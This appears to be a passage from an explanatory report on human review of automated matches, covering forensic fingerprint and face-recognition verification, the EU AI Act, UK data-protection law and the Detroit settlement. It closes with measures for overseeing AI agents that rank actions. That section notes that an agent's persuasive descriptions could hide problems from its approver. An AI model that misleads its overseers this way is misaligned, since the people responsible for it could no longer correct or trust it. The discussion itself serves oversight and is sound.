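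Blind verification needs a lot of staff. When a Dutch examiner reports a hit, two more compare the prints separately, and neither can open the other's file. If they disagree, another three may examine and discuss the prints, which can bring the total to eight. The police often skip this last stage because other fingerprints have already identified the same person.

In the Dutch system, a print reaches the two verifiers only after a colleague has reported a hit, so they can guess the colleague's conclusion without being told. A laboratory could prevent this by also sending verifiers pairs that the first examiner rejected, though this would add to their work. The problem is more obvious in the American ballistics database, whose output includes the statement that a "lead must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". This wording strongly suggests to the examiner that the result should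 be a match.

### Planting known answers

An organisation can plant known non-matches as fillers in a real comparison, or send reviewers test cases disguised as real ones. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested fillers with 347 students. Some compared a crime-scene fingerprint with the suspect's print alone. Others saw the suspect's print among three fillers and found out immediately if they had picked a filler.

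| Answer | Suspect's print alone | Suspect's print with three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect picked | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Innocent suspect picked | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Filler picked when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% |
| Correct answer of "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% |

With half of the suspects guilty, fillers raised the share of suspect picks that were right from 65% to 74%. But this gain may depend on the particular prints. When the suspect was innocent, the suspect's print received only 18% of all picks, less than the 25% it would get from an equal split among four prints. The print of a suspect found by a database search would probably resemble the crime-scene print more than most fillers do. If innocent suspects' prints had received even an equal share, only 68% of suspect picks would have been right, hardly better than the 65% without fillers.

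The fillers also reduced correct identifications by more than 40% and made students more overconfident, even though they learned of their errors. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students had similar results. Trained examiners would presumably pick far fewer fillers, so both the benefits and the harms might be smaller in a real laboratory.

Fillers can also expose errors in real casework. For face lists, Stewart and Kukucka suggest using lookalikes who had died before the crime.

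Disguised test cases leave real comparisons unchanged. Houston's programme uses them, and *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues) describes 21 cartridge-case tests that Dutch police submitted as real cases in 2015 and 2016. Volunteers in studies know they are being tested, a problem that Undark (2026) raises and disguised tests avoid.

Open tests can understate or overstate error rates. Error rates on commercial firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and the president of the company that makes them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier. But in the 2023 test, some examiners assumed that one of the bullets had to match. A good programme needs some lists that include the target and some that don't.

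Measuring reviewers' error rates also takes many tests. A reviewer who makes no false alarms on 20 target-absent lists could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 14%. With 150 or so lists, as in Houston, that upper limit would be 2%. A small office could therefore measure its reviewers as a group but would struggle to measure each one.

### Choosing reviewers by testing them

White and colleagues told Parliament that face recognition ability is a stable and largely genetic trait. They advised selecting people by tests of this ability, because training has much smaller benefits and commercial courses are often ineffective even when trainees like them. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, but training the rest might do little for their accuracy.

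A single test is not enough to select reviewers. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, scores on a well-known face memory test did not predict accuracy on the study's own task. An employer would do better to test applicants on lists like the ones they would review, including some where the machine is wrong. Skill may not protect people from bias. In one experiment, biasing information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. Selection also leaves fewer people to do the work, and some existing staff may fail the test.

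### Requiring evidence other than resemblance

In several wrongful arrests, the same resemblance may have misled the software, the reviewer and a witness. A police force can guard against this by requiring evidence other than resemblance before an arrest, or even before a lineup.

With the invented rates used for Richardson's case, a witness's identification raises odds of 1 to 4 only to 1 to 2. Phone records could raise them much further. If the records put a man near the scene at the time of the crime, and this would be true of 80% of guilty suspects but only 2% of innocent ones, odds of 1 to 4 would rise to 10 to 1. The records would be much weaker evidence if he lived next door to the scene.

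Probability and past cases support this rule, but it hasn't been tested in experiments the way fillers have. It will also prevent police from acting on some correct leads, especially in minor crimes for which they can't justify obtaining phone records.

### An eight-face list from search to report

A police force could combine these procedures as follows. The people and figures are invented.

Analyst A receives a still from a shop camera and knows nothing about the suspect or the investigation. Before searching, A decides that the image is usable and notes a wide jaw, an attached earlobe and a possible mark on the left cheek. The software returns eight faces, which A sees in random order without names, scores or criminal records. A rates each face, finding moderate support for the fifth and rejecting the others. Only after recording these ratings does A learn that the software ranked the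 fifth face third, and A keeps the original answer.

Analyst B then reviews the same eight faces in a different order. B also receives lists on which A picked nobody, as well as some planted tests, so B can't tell whether A made a choice. B picks the same face, though with weaker support. If B had picked another face or answered "none", the force would have reported no candidate. (It could instead combine the two sets of ratings with the software's scores by fusion.)

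In planted tests with images of similar quality, both analysts pick the true match on 40% of the lists that contain it and agree on a wrong person on 4%. On lists that don't contain the true match, they agree on somebody 8% of the time. If 300 out of 1,000 lists contain the true match, the force will send out 120 right leads and 68 wrong ones, so 64% will be right. A single analyst with a 60% hit rate, a 20% misidentification rate and a 40% false-alarm rate would produce 180 right leads and 340 wrong ones, so 35% would be right. Adding the second analyst would therefore prevent 272 wrong leads but lose 60 right ones.

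The report can say that two analysts, working separately and without scores, chose the same person from eight faces that software had selected as similar to the image. It should describe the image quality, which features match and which differ, the size of the gallery and the error rates from the planted tests. It shouldn't give the 64% as the probability that this person is the thief, because the force doesn't know how many of its real lists contain the true match. It also shouldn't call the result an identification or describe the analysts as independent confirmation of the software.

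The detective must then find evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, and look for an alibi as well as signs of guilt. Any warrant application should include the report and whatever counts against the suspect. There is a reason for each step, but a police force would need to test the whole procedure because the steps may work less well together than separately.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

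Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from surveillance footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

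Making reviewers aware of the risk of relying too much on AI may not change their judgments much. Participants in a study by Naser and colleagues became no more accurate when told to ignore the percentages, and raters in a study by Jain and colleagues followed an AI's errors despite a warning.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests two judgments, but the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

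The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the organisations that run face searches could therefore be exempt. There may also be disputes about when the rule starts to apply, since police often describe a search result as a lead rather than an identification.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as law enforcement and employment. For AI in products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

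The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a face search of recorded footage. They must document every search in the police file, which would make it harder to hide one from a court.

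Regulators will have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer has had training and can reject a candidate, but only a test where the correct decisions are already known could show how often the reviewer rejects the wrong candidates.

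### "Meaningful" involvement under data-protection law

Data-protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation might try to avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every result. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* addresses this by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The *Automated individual decision-making* provisions of the Data Protection Act 2018 apply the same test to law enforcement and came fully into force in February 2026.

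Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a human reviewer must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Under European regulators' guidelines on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the review must be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

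A recruiter who approves every candidate on a shortlist without opening the applications would probably fail these tests. A recruiter who reads each application and has the power to reject the software's choices would probably pass, even if the software's ranking strongly influenced every decision. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, reports evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

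### The Detroit settlement

In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition search, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They may hold such a lineup only if they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of face recognition and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

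In Detroit, a witness's choice from such a lineup isn't enough corroboration, a point the Kentucky ruling left open. The rule also protects the witness's memory from a premature lineup.

The legal rules differ in how much they demand beyond having a person present:

| Rule | What it requires | Independence | Measured reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | People who can understand and override the system | Not required | Not required |
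| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by two competent people | Partly, since the second may know the first's answer | Not required |
| UK data-protection law | Meaningful human involvement | Not required | Not required |
| Detroit settlement | Other evidence before a lineup | Required of the evidence | Not required |

The AI Act requires the software itself to be appropriately accurate, but an organisation could comply with all these rules without finding out how often its reviewers accept a wrong candidate.

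### Can oversight rules legitimise a bad tool?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough for governments to use, and by shifting responsibility from the officials who adopted the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

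In its plans for face recognition, the Australian government promised that technology alone would never make a decision identifying someone. That promise offers limited reassurance, because the Australian passport reviewers whom White and colleagues tested got about half of their lists wrong.

Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

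Supporters of human oversight can reply that it makes somebody accountable. If an officer has to sign a report, a court can ask that officer to explain it. But accountability doesn't make the officer more accurate, and a junior employee may take the blame for a system that senior officials bought.

The case for human involvement is stronger in appeals than in the initial review. Jalil Richardson went free because his lawyer could show prosecutors his timesheets. Someone hearing an appeal has evidence the original reviewer lacked, so their judgment can add much more than a second look at the same faces. UK law gives people subject to important automated decisions the right to contest them and obtain human intervention. But an appeal comes late, and Richardson had already been in jail.

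People can also catch gross errors, such as a match between two obviously different faces, which is a good reason to keep a reviewer even with a very accurate system. But a reviewer who catches these errors may still miss a close lookalike, so an agency shouldn't treat catching them as evidence that the reviewer can be trusted with plausible matches.

These replies are compatible with much of Green's argument, because they give reasons to keep people involved, whereas Green objects to treating their involvement as proof that a system is safe. Green's proposal would also allow some forms of review. Fingerprint bureaus could cite large studies in which examiners rejected nearly all the wrong candidates, but a police force that let untrained officers choose from face lists would have little such evidence. However, delaying a tool until there is good evidence for its oversight, as Green proposes,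 could prolong the use of an even less accurate method, such as relying on eyewitnesses alone.

### Approving options ranked by an AI agent

An AI agent may give a person a ranked list of actions, such as ways to fix a fault in a company's software, and ask which one to carry out. This person is in a similar position to someone reviewing face-recognition matches, but the agent often describes the options as well as ranking them. A persuasive description could hide a problem, and the best option may not be on the list.

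The forensic procedures suggest some precautions for reviewing AI-ranked shortlists, though researchers have not shown how well they work there. Before seeing the options, the approver can write down what an acceptable solution must do. The software can then show the options in random order, without a recommendation, and always include "none of these". If an action would be hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, the approver should check evidence the AI agent didn't produce, like a backup or the results of a separate test. Another AI model's approval may add little assurance if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

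The company also needs to measure how well its approvers catch harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a week, ten of them harmful, and the approver rejects four of the harmful ones and 20 harmless ones. The records will show 24 rejections and 976 approvals. An approver who rejected 24 requests at random would have the same totals but would probably catch none of the harmful ones. The company could tell the two approvers apart by planting harmful requests that its systems would block even if the approver accepted them.
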